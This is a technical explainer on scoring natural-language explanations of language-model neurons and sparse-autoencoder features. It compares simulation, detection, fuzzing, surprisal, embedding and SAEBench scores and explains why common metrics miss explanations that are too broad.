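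In their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give another reason for including the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. No short explanation could predict everything a polysemantic neuron does, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the method would work if researchers solved that problem. A neuron's strongest passages are more likely to share one meaning. OpenAI also reported scores on purely random text, which were lower.

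The random passages are meant to penalise explanations that are too broad, but five of them are a weak check. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose each of the five top passages contains one such "stop", three after "don't" and two after "won't", and the word appears nowhere else in the ten passages. The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, but it leads to perfect predictions and a score of 1. The explanation "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow and misses two of the five activations, so it scores about 0.77 if all five are equally strong.

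Mixing active and inactive passages also rewards a simulator for recognising the right passages, even if it cannot find the right tokens. In the worked example, predicting 5 at every token of the first passage and 0 at every token of the second would score 0.38. OpenAI's files list the top passages first, and a rule that predicts activity in the first five passages scores 0.227 on average, more than GPT-4 scored.

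The set also contains few weak activations. But OpenAI released samples from several ranges of activation strength, along with the top and random passages, so researchers can score the old explanations on a more representative mix.

### The results from 2023

GPT-4's average score across the neurons of GPT-2 XL was 0.151, according to Choi and colleagues. In Chen's random sample of 400 neurons, the average was 0.160 and the median was 0.099. A small number of neurons with very high scores raised the average above the median. In most layers, the most common scores were close to zero.

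Scores also fell in the later layers, and fell sharply when Bills and colleagues tried the method on larger subject models. OpenAI suggested that the two declines might be connected, with later layers harder to explain.

One experiment suggests that the low scores were due in large part to the neurons themselves. Bills and colleagues looked for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain. They started with a random combination, had GPT-4 explain and simulate it, and adjusted the combination to raise its correlation with GPT-4's predictions. They repeated these steps with a new explanation each time. In layer 10, the resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons.

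The method could evidently produce high scores. But the search was designed to find combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could simulate well, and GPT-2 XL may make no special use of them. OpenAI also trained models with different activation functions, the formulas that determine a neuron's output, and found that this could raise the scores.

The low scores were also partly due to the simulator. Larger simulators did better, but Atkinson and Feucht report that even the best were worse than people at the task. The 2023 averages therefore understate how good the explanations were, though the scores alone don't show by how much.

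### Choosing a simulator

Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three scorers. The table shows the median scores.

| Scorer | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 8B | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Replacing Llama 70B with Claude raised the median simulation score by 0.04 when Claude was the simulator, but by only 0.01 when it was the explainer. So if two papers use different simulators, the one with the higher scores may well have the worse explanations.

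Claude's higher scores probably reflect better predictions. On a set of 100 features, the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores was 0.69 with Llama 70B as the simulator and 0.75 with Claude. The correlations between simulation scores and three other tests rose by similar amounts, which would be surprising if Claude merely inflated the scores.

A weak simulator lowers the score of a good explanation because it fails to infer what the explanation implies. Suppose the return-and-reversal feature is tested on two four-token passages, one containing "retreat" and the other "regression", and has an activation of 10 on each of those words and 0 elsewhere. A capable simulator with the right explanation predicts both activations and scores 1. A weaker one does not connect "regression" with going back, so it predicts 10 for "retreat" and 0 for "regression", and scores 0.65. A capable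 simulator with the bad explanation "the word *retreat*" would make the same predictions and also score 0.65.

To investigate a low score, one can keep the explanation and try a stronger simulator. A large rise would suggest that the original simulator was the problem. If the score stays low, the explanation may leave out something that no reader could infer. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. It correctly identified the kind of text, but the simulator had to guess which parts of each URL would activate the feature.

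Simulation works better when the explanation points to particular words. Another feature's explanation was a long description of logical operators and conjunctions, "including simple addition". The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about the cost of a unit plus installation, and the explanation scored 0.73.

Chen also compared simulators on OpenAI's neurons, using GPT-4's original explanations and passages. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.125 against GPT-4's 0.160, and a sign test showed no clear difference. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, averaged 0.197 and beat GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons. Its developer does not disclose its training data, which may include OpenAI's release, public since 2023.

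Jev's lead also depends on the scoring formula. Chen repeated the comparison with rank correlation, which uses only the order of the activations, not the distances between them. Jev then averaged 0.074 and GPT-4 0.083, a difference that could be due to chance. Jev's advantage was mostly in telling active passages from inactive ones, and much less in picking out tokens within a passage.

### Training a simulator

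Choi and colleagues trained their simulator, a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to output an activation from 0 to 10 directly at each token. The trained model needs only the description and the passage, with no instructions, worked examples or placeholder slots.

Choi and colleagues trained their simulator in two stages because good descriptions were scarce, and a model trained on wrong descriptions learns to connect words with unrelated activations. They first trained a simulator on about 2,100 neurons, pairing passages with randomly chosen descriptions from GPT-4o-mini. They used it to pick the best description for each of another 2,000 neurons, then trained a second simulator on those descriptions.

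The result is cheap to run. Scoring 25 descriptions for each sign of all 458,752 neurons took 2,891 GPU hours and cost $5,174. At that rate, scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost about $90, compared with the $3,600 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for Llama 70B.

The automated descriptions scored 0.61 with the trained simulator and 0.38 with the prompted Llama 70B. Choi and colleagues expected the trained simulator to give higher scores because they had trained it for the task and had not tried to improve Llama's prompt. The difference of 0.23 is far larger than most changes to an explainer produce, so scores from this simulator cannot be compared with OpenAI's or delphi's. The test set was also different, with 20 top passages and five random ones.

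The evidence that the simulator interprets descriptions as people do is indirect. The simulator tended to give high scores to human and automated descriptions of the same neurons, which suggests that the same neurons were difficult for both the simulator and the human annotator. Choi and colleagues say that this is not enough to guarantee agreement with human preferences. As a more direct approach, they propose having people predict activations from descriptions and training the simulator to match those predictions.

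Unlike prompting, training can teach a model where activations usually occur, so that it relies less on the explanation. Chen demonstrated this with a much smaller model, trained on Neuronpedia's stored passages for 360 features and tested on 100 others. It scored 0.526, while an identical model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as high. In most of those passages the strongest activation is on the middle token, a pattern both models could learn without explanations. On passages where the strongest activation could be anywhere, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193.

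Transluce's simulator could not have learned that shortcut, because its passages were cut without regard to where the neuron was active, but it may have learned others. Training the same simulator without descriptions would show how much of the 0.61 depends on them.

The simulator for features that Transluce released in 2025 comes with its own scoring code and does not run in standard libraries alone.

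### Whether predicting strength is worth it

Simulation requires predicting how strongly a feature activates at each token, as well as whether it activates. Paulo and colleagues argue that this extra detail matters little for SAE features, because a feature is inactive on nearly every token. Most of the variation is therefore between active and inactive tokens, rather than in strength among the active ones.

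We can check this by imagining a simulator that marks every active token correctly but predicts the same strength for all of them. Its score follows from a formula that Chen derives for a similar case:

*r* = √[(1 − *π*) / (1 − *π* + *κ*²)]

Here *π* is the share of tokens that are active, and *κ* is the standard deviation of the active tokens' activation strengths divided by their mean. If 1% of tokens are active and *κ* is 0.5, the score is 0.89. If *κ* is 1, the score is 0.71, which leaves about half the variation unexplained. So Paulo and colleagues' claim holds well for features whose active tokens have fairly similar strengths, but less well for features with a few very strong activations and many weak ones.

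Chen's results with Jev fit this argument reasonably well. On SAE features, a yes-or-no scale scored 0.50 and a ten-level scale scored 0.48. On OpenAI's neurons, which are less sparse, the ten-level scale scored about 0.02 higher than the yes-or-no scale. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost $2,222 with the ten-level scale and $931 with the yes-or-no scale.

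## Detection, fuzzing and other sorting tests

In a 131,000-feature SAE, the average feature is active on less than 0.05% of tokens, so most of the variation is between active and inactive tokens. Paulo and colleagues therefore treated the explanation as a classifier that sorts passages by whether they activate the feature, instead of asking scorers to predict activation strengths.

They built four tests on this idea. In detection and fuzzing, a language model answers yes or no for each passage. In surprisal and embedding scoring, the software calculates a number for each passage, and the score depends on how well these numbers separate the two groups.

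### The test set

Each feature gets 200 test passages. Half of them activate it, with ten from each decile of activation strength, and the other half are random passages that don't. The score for detection and fuzzing is the balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

If the scorer accepts 70 of the 100 activating passages and rejects 90 of the 100 others, the score is 0.80. A scorer that accepts every passage or rejects every passage gets 0.5. Because the two groups are the same size, the score is also the share of the 200 answers that are right.

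The deciles give weak activations as much weight as strong ones. A scorer that recognised every passage from the five strongest deciles and none from the five weakest would score 0.75, even with no false alarms. The even split between active and inactive passages is also artificial, so the same scorer could raise far more false alarms in ordinary text than its score suggests.

### Detection

Each prompt gives the scorer the explanation and five unmarked passages in random order. The scorer returns a list with a one or a zero for each passage. Testing one feature takes 40 such prompts, each with different passages.

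Detection is a lenient test because the scorer gets credit for recognising the right kind of passage even if it cannot identify which token activates the feature.

The prompt that Paulo and colleagues published has some flaws. One of its worked examples uses an explanation about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answer accepts a passage about a tackle and a guard but rejects one about a defensive end, so it is hard to tell how broadly the scorer should read the explanation. The scorer must also judge whether tokens are "mislabeled", which makes sense for fuzzing but not for a test without labels. Large models can evidently handle these flaws, but smaller ones might do better with a clearer prompt.

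### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, the scorer again sees five passages at a time, but some of the tokens are in double angle brackets. In activating passages, the brackets mark the tokens on which the feature is active. In the other passages no token is active, but the software marks some anyway. The scorer has to judge whether every marked token fits the explanation, and should answer 0 if any does not. In the football example, one passage has marks on "defensive" and on "to the", and the right answer is 0 because "to the" has nothing to do with football.

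Delphi's first version, from 2024, put the wrong marks in activating passages. This is a stricter test because the scorer can't judge from the passage alone and must know which of its tokens matter. Scorers mostly failed to spot the wrong marks. The later version puts them in unrelated passages, where they are much easier to reject, and Chen found that their number and position can reveal the answer.

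### The right word in the wrong context

One feature in Gemma 2 9B scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. Its explanation described "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. The feature is active on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax" and on "is needed" in a sentence beginning "This is needed because".

In fuzzing, the scorer was given a sentence with "is" marked and correctly accepted it, because "is" is a linking verb. In detection, it was given the same sentence without the mark and wrongly rejected it. It also accepted a sentence about spending money to prevent problems, which contains "is better in the long run" but does not activate the feature. The explanation describes the active words well enough but omits what is special about their context, which may be that the verb follows "this", as it does in both activating examples.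 A detection score of 0.43 is about what an unrelated explanation would get. When Paulo and colleagues tested explanations of other features, the middle half scored between 0.45 and 0.58.

An explanation may name the right word but omit a context that the feature also requires. This omission lowers the detection score only if the word is common. If the scorer accepts every passage that contains the word, it correctly classifies all the activating passages and the random passages that don't contain the word. For fuzzing, suppose each non-activating passage has one mark on a random token.

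| How common the word is | Random 32-token passages that contain it | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 tokens | 81% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 100 tokens | 28% | 0.86 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 10,000 tokens | 0.3% | 0.998 | over 0.999 |

The two scores are far apart when the word is very common, as they were for the linking verbs, but when the word is rare, the incomplete explanation gets a nearly perfect score on both. The feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" is closer to the rare-word case, so neither test would do much to show that "the word *stop*" is too broad.

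An explanation can also make the opposite mistake and get the context right but the token wrong. If a feature is active on full stops in recipes, the explanation "recipes" should do well on detection, but in fuzzing the scorer may not count a marked full stop as an example of a recipe. Paulo and colleagues recommend running both tests, since a gap between the scores can hint at what the explanation lacks.

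### Surprisal scoring

Surprisal scoring uses a base model, one trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions. If an explanation is good, reading it first should make the activating passages easier to predict. For each passage, the software calculates

information value = log *p*(passage | explanation) − log *p*(passage | default)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the passage, and the default is a fixed dummy explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". Subtracting the second term corrects for the fact that some passages are harder to predict than others whatever the model has read.

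Suppose the return-and-reversal explanation raises the log-probability of a passage about a retreat from −42 to −38. The information value is 4, so the explanation makes the passage e⁴, or about 55, times more probable. A second activating passage has a value of 1, and two non-activating passages have values of −1 and 2.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random activating passage ranks above a random non-activating one. Here the activating passage ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, as with balanced accuracy, but AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold above which a value counts as a yes.

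Paulo and colleagues think their version, which used the base model of Llama 3.1 70B, could be improved. One likely weakness is that an explanation affects the probability of only a few words in a passage, so small changes in the probabilities of all the other words add noise.

### Embedding scoring

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query and ranks the test passages by how similar their embeddings are to the explanation's embedding. A small model with 400 million parameters produces the embeddings. Similarity is measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. The score is again the AUROC. An embedding model with seven billion parameters gave similar scores.

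The embedding covers the whole passage, so this test works best when the explanation describes a topic, and much less well when the feature responds to one small word. The explanation about logical operators and conjunctions, which scored 0.73 on simulation, scored only 0.43 here. A sentence in which "plus" joins two costs doesn't resemble a description of logical operators.

Conversely, an explanation that described words that connect clauses or indicate "direction, movement, or progression" scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages mentioned motion, so they ranked high on embedding. But the simulator picked the wrong words, such as "waited" in a passage where the feature was active on part of "to close down".

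### What the tests cost

The published prices for detection and fuzzing are for 100 passages per feature, so the full test with 200 costs twice as much. For 100,000 features, the full detection test costs about $1,200 with Llama 70B and $11,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fuzzing costs about $1,400 and $12,400 with the same models. Embedding scoring costs about $100. Surprisal scoring needs no written answers, but it runs each passage through a large model twice.

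In a detection test, about 70% of the text the scorer reads is the same instructions and worked examples, repeated for every five passages, so caching could lower these prices too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) repeats EleutherAI's early measurements, in which detection and fuzzing used about a fifth as many tokens as simulation and ran 17 times faster. Simulation was slower partly because extra software forced the simulator's answers into a valid format, so the token count is the fairer comparison.

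### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 explanations with all four tests and with simulation. The features came from four layers of the 131,000-feature Gemma SAE. The table gives the rank correlations, which differ from the ordinary (Pearson) correlations by at most 0.02.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
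| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

In this order, each test correlates most strongly with the ones next to it, and the correlations fall steadily with distance. The order runs from tests about particular tokens to tests about whole passages. A simulator mostly has to find the active tokens, and a fuzzing scorer has to judge tokens that are already marked, which is why their scores correlate so strongly. A detection scorer can look for a particular word but doesn't have to. Embedding and surprisal scoring depend on the whole passage.

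In Paulo and colleagues' table, simulation correlates least with the other scores. Its four correlations average 0.41, compared with 0.47 for surprisal, which they describe as the least correlated. Simulation is the oldest score, but if a newer score disagrees with it, that is not by itself a reason to prefer simulation.

Fuzzing and detection scores also agree outside Gemma. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.71 between them on 56 features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. Some of this agreement may come from shared faults, because both tests use the same explanations and usually the same scorer model.

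Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scoring to quickly separate good explanations from bad ones, and fuzzing and detection to examine explanations more closely. Of the five scores, fuzzing came closest to human ratings.

### Choosing a scorer

For the same explanations, Llama 8B as the scorer gives lower fuzzing and detection scores than Llama 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about nine times as much as Llama 70B but doesn't give higher scores. Its detection scores are also more spread out, with the middle half running from 0.58 to 0.87, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for Llama 70B.

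Other pairs of models differ more. Chen recalculated the scores of fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. The average was 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the scorer and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B. This 0.05 gap is larger than the effect of most changes to the explainer, but some of it may come from the explanations if they differed between runs.

A weak scorer may also rank features differently from a strong one. Paulo and Belrose tested five models on picking the odd passage out of five. The four larger models' scores correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91, but Llama 8B's correlated with theirs at only 0.58 to 0.65. Llama 8B picked the right passage 27% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Detection is an easier task, so a weak scorer probably changes the rankings less there, but one can't assume that a small scorer gives the same ranking as a large one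 with lower scores.

### SAEBench's score

The interpretability score in *SAEBench* is a small detection test. For each of 1,000 features per SAE, GPT-4o mini writes an explanation, then uses it to judge which of 14 unmarked passages activate the feature. Two are the passages that activate it most strongly, two are sampled with a preference for strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the features. The test takes about nine minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card.

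The scale differs from delphi's because ten of the 14 passages are random. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that rejects everything gets 10 of 14 right and scores 0.71, whereas its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. A judge that recognises only the two strongest passages scores 0.86. Scores therefore range from about 0.7 for a useless explanation to 1 for a perfect one. A single feature's score is coarse, since each answer changes it by 0.07, but averaging over 1,000 features removes most of that noise.

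*SAEBench* uses the score to compare seven SAE designs at several sizes and levels of sparsity. The score generally rises with the number of features in every design, and SAEs with fewer features active at once often do better. The score is less useful for choosing between designs. *SAEBench* acknowledges that it has been hard to find statistically significant differences between them with automated interpretability, and cites Anthropic's finding that most are about equal to one another but better than the original design.

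Later papers have nevertheless adopted it as a standard. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses it to measure interpretability when testing whether more interpretable SAEs are more useful. *CE-Bench* (2025) proposes a score based on contrasts between texts, and calls SAEBench's results the "ground truth" for checking it. But it sets the weight of one term, a penalty for sparsity, to bring its score as close as possible to those of existing methods. The score's agreement with SAEBench is therefore partly a result of that choice, and is weak evidence that either score is right.

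### The same test with other formulas

Papers that report "detection" or "fuzzing" may be using different formulas. Delphi's current version reports F1 scores, according to EleutherAI, as does *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025):

F1 = 2 × correct yeses / (2 × correct yeses + false alarms + misses)

On delphi's balanced test set, a scorer that labels every example positive has an F1 of 0.67 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so an F1 of 0.7 may be much less impressive than a balanced accuracy of 0.7. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* also reports a version of F1 adjusted for how often each feature is active, because those rates differ by many orders of magnitude.

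van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use AUROC for both tests. Their detection test also takes its activating passages from the strongest activations instead of from all ten deciles, so an explanation that misses the weak ones would lose nothing.

### Harder counterexamples

Because random passages rarely expose an explanation that is too broad, several newer methods make the sorting harder.

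Delphi now has an option for "hard negatives", which are non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones. It finds them by embedding both kinds of passage and searching for the closest matches. Delphi also gives the explainer some of these counterexamples so that it can write a narrower explanation. Scores from this mode are not comparable with scores from random passages, since a drop may be due only to the harder test.

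*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) takes its counterexamples from other features. To compute its discrimination score, it finds the features that are most often active in the same places as the one being tested, then pairs a passage for the original feature with a passage for one of these neighbours. A judge rates how well the explanation fits each passage, and the score is the share of pairs in which it fits its own feature's passage better. The explanation "the word *stop*" should score badly if a neighbouring feature is active on "stop" in other contexts.

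The paper also proposes dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the explanation, which requires no new judgments. In one set of published labels, 101 features fall under "plural nouns", so a detection score of 0.90 would drop to about 0.009. This penalty is crude because the label may be true of all 101 features, and the result is no longer on a scale where 0.5 means chance. But it does flag labels that are useless for telling features apart, which ordinary detection does not.

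Van der Ben and colleagues include a measure called purity. A scorer rates how well each passage fits the explanation, from 0 to 2, and the software checks whether the passages that fit have the highest activations. A strong activation on a passage that doesn't fit lowers the score, even if the explanation describes most of the others well. They mainly studied whether scores stay stable when the pipeline changes. Of the four tests they compared, detection was the most stable, while fuzzing was unreliable under every change they tried.

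## Whether a score falls when the explanation is wrong

An explanation can be completely wrong, or it can be roughly right but too broad or too narrow. The usual tests are good at detecting completely wrong explanations, since an explanation written for a different feature scores close to chance. They are much worse at detecting explanations that are too broad or too narrow, mainly because features are rare in ordinary text but common in the tests.

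A scorer that accepts 90% of the passages that activate a feature and 5% of those that don't has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.90 + 0.95) = 0.925, well above the typical detection score. If a million passages of ordinary text include 100 that activate the feature, the same scorer accepts 90 of those 100 and 49,995 (5%) of the other 999,900, so fewer than 2 in every 1,000 accepted passages activate the feature.

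| Passages that activate the feature | Balanced accuracy | Accepted passages that really activate it | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.925 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.925 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.925 | 1.8% | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.925 | 0.18% | 0.004 |

In the first row, as in delphi's test set, half the passages activate the feature. F1 is high there too, so changing the formula doesn't help if the test set keeps that mix. Real features belong further down the table, since most are active in less than 0.1% of the text Paulo and colleagues used, as they note.

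A test with 100 random non-activating passages is also too small to measure wrong acceptances at the rates that matter. In the last row, for half of the scorer's acceptances to be right, it could wrongly accept only about one non-activating passage in 11,000. A scorer that wrongly accepts one in 100 has a 37% chance of making no such errors on the test, yet over 99% of its acceptances in ordinary text would be wrong.

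False alarms do little harm to someone reading a label next to a passage where the feature is known to be active. But someone who uses the label to predict where the feature will be active would be wrong almost every time.

### Choosing the counterexamples

The feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" shows how much the score depends on the non-activating passages. Suppose that 10 passages in 10,000 contain the word "stop", and that only one of the ten activates the feature. The explanation "the word *stop*" is then wrong about the other nine. But there is a 91% chance that none of 100 random non-activating passages contains the word, and the explanation then gets a perfect detection score. If all 100 contained "stop" in other contexts, the scorer would mark every one as activating and the score would drop to 0.5.

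Paulo and colleagues expect this problem to grow as SAEs get larger and their features more specific. As a remedy, they suggest taking counterexamples from other features with similar decoder directions. A larger SAE often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones, so features with similar directions should be active on closely related text. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it EleutherAI's own, in which a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish between similar features.

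Delphi's hard negatives, which it finds by comparing embeddings, should expose an explanation that names only the topic. They may be less useful for the "stop" feature, because an embedding reflects the whole passage and the closest match to a sentence about not stopping the music may be another sentence about music. "Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability" bases its discrimination score on features that are active in the same places, so the score works only if the SAE has a suitable neighbour.

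Testing an explanation on near-misses shows whether it separates correct cases from similar incorrect ones, but not how often it would be wrong in ordinary text. For example, the "stop" explanation is right one time in ten whether its score is 1 or 0.5.

### Removing and adding labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested the scoring formulas. It first showed that 19 existing studies evaluate explanations in essentially the same way. Each study compares a list of the neuron's activations on a set of inputs with a list of labels recording how far the explained concept is present in each input. The studies differ in the formula that compares the lists, the source of the labels, the choice of inputs, and whether each entry stands for a whole input or a part of it, such as a token. The labels can come from people, an existing dataset or a model, and a simulator's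 predictions count as labels too.

They illustrate the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active only on the three pets. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

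| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to both dogs and cats, the explanation "animal" is too broad but gets perfect recall, while "dog" and "cat" are each too narrow but get perfect precision. A common check on image models shows people the pictures that activate a neuron most and asks whether they fit the explanation. This measures only recall, so "animal" would pass.

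Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two mistakes into tests that alter the labels of a correct explanation. The missing labels test removes each positive label with a probability of one half, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive labels at random until there are about twice as many, as if the explanation were too broad. The score should fall in both tests, and they required a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

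Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The table shows the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | no |
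| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 88% | 60% | no |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |

The reason is again that activations are rare. Take a perfect explanation of a neuron that is active on a share *π* of inputs, and add as many wrong labels as there are right ones. Half of the inputs that now fit the explanation leave the neuron inactive. But those wrong labels are spread over a huge number of non-activating inputs, so balanced accuracy falls by only

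½ × *π* / (1 − *π*)

If the neuron is active on one input in 10,000, balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.99995, while F1 falls to 0.67 and the correlation to 0.71. Balanced accuracy drops by more than the required 0.001 only if the neuron is active on more than about one input in 500. When the labels are yes or no, AUROC falls by the same amount as balanced accuracy.

So most scores in the open pipelines are poor at detecting overly broad explanations. These include Paulo and colleagues' balanced accuracy and AUROC, OpenAI's correlation on top-and-random passages, and SAEBench's share of correct answers. F1 passed when inputs were in their natural proportions, but on a balanced test set like delphi's, the extra labels from a broad explanation would lower it no more than they lower balanced accuracy. The version of F1 in "Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability" avoids this problem by adjusting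 for how often each feature is active.

Real mistakes may not be random. An explainer that goes wrong on a dog neuron is more likely to write "animals" than to add arbitrary pictures, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories. They got almost the same results. They regard passing the test as a minimum requirement, not proof that a metric is good. Failing it doesn't rule out balanced accuracy in every setting either, because balanced accuracy drops sharply when the non-activating passages are near-misses.

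### Neurons and functions with known answers

A more direct check is whether a metric picks out the right explanation when it is already known. In an image classifier, each neuron in the final layer stands for a known category. Oikarinen and colleagues scored these and other neurons with known concepts against many candidate explanations, and measured how consistently the correct neuron-explanation pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect metric would get 1, and random guessing about 0.

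Correlation did best, with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87 and AUPRC with 0.84. F1 scored 0.81, and balanced accuracy did almost as well, with 0.80, despite failing the extra labels test. This is probably because many of the wrong candidates were quite different concepts, which are easier to reject than slightly broader versions of the right one.

Correlation scored only 0.66 on top-and-random inputs, though some of that drop may be noise, since it used 50 inputs per neuron. Rank correlation scored 0.09, or 0.34 on top-and-random inputs. Jev lost its lead over GPT-4 when Chen switched to rank correlation, but these low scores make that weak evidence against Jev.

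Researchers don't know the correct explanation for a neuron in the middle of a model, but they can build artificial neurons with known explanations, as MAIA's developers did. *FIND* (2023) is a benchmark of functions whose structure is known in advance. The system being tested chooses inputs, such as the names of countries, looks at the outputs and writes a description. The developers can compare that description with others or use it to predict the function's output. They concluded that methods relying only on the language models of the time were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability tasks robustly. The benchmark mainly tests the explainer, but the same functions could be used to check whether the right description gets a higher score than a wrong one.

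CoSy, a 2024 method for image models by Kopf and colleagues, uses an image generator to make pictures from the explanation. It then compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary ones. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, CoSy uses two formulas, the difference between the average activations and AUROC with the activation as the predictor. Both fail the missing labels test. If a neuron is active on all cats, the explanation "black cat" is too narrow, but it scores very well because it produces only pictures that activate the neuron.

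The choice of formulas is understandable, because some of the ordinary pictures contain the concept but aren't labelled with it, and a formula sensitive to missing labels would penalise the explanation for them. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated inputs and testing recall separately on existing data.

### OpenAI's most confident explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had already combined the two in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They drew a random sample of 300 from OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such explanations, more than the thousand or so that OpenAI had first reported.

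To test whether an explanation was too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. If the neuron stayed inactive on the phrase, the explanation had wrongly predicted an activation. To test whether it was too narrow, they searched a large corpus for text that did activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fitted the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

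Precision was 0.64, so neurons stayed inactive on more than a third of the phrases that fitted their explanations. Recall was 0.50, so half of the activating text did not fit. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons, so OpenAI's explanations did contain information about the neurons. But the neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The neuron explained as four-digit years was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

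Huang and colleagues show how such an explanation can get a top score in OpenAI's test. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and the explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The five top passages all contain "2000", so the explanation correctly predicts the neuron's activity on them. Its score falls only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

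Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. Every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, which is too little variation to conclude from this correlation that simulation scores are useless.

The test is also strict in counting any activation above zero, however weak. OpenAI claimed only that explanations with these scores accounted for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, so some of the misses may be weak activations outside that claim. The precision figure also treats all 20 phrases equally, although some are far more common than others, so it could be quite different in ordinary text. Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons, and the results were even less encouraging.

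### Separating the causes

A low F1 doesn't show whether the problem is the explanation or the feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to help distinguish the two. Detection starts with passages that do or don't activate the feature and checks whether they fit the explanation. FADE's first three measures start with texts that do or don't fit the explanation and compare how strongly they activate the feature.

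For *clarity*, a language model writes new texts from the explanation, and the software compares the feature's activations on them with those on ordinary text. For *responsiveness*, the model rates existing passages from 0 (the concept is absent) to 2 (clearly present). The software drops those rated 1 and compares the other two groups. Both measures use the same formula:

score = |2 × AUROC − 1|

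Here AUROC is the probability that a text that fits the explanation has a higher activation than one that doesn't, and the score at chance is 0 instead of 0.5. Because the score takes an absolute value, an explanation can also score well by describing text that makes a neuron's activation strongly negative.

*Purity* uses the same rated passages as responsiveness. The software sorts them by activation and works down the list:

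purity = Σ (*r*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ₋₁) × *p*ⱼ

At each position *j*, *r*ⱼ is the share of all fitting passages found so far, and *p*ⱼ is the share of passages so far that fit. The result is the average precision.

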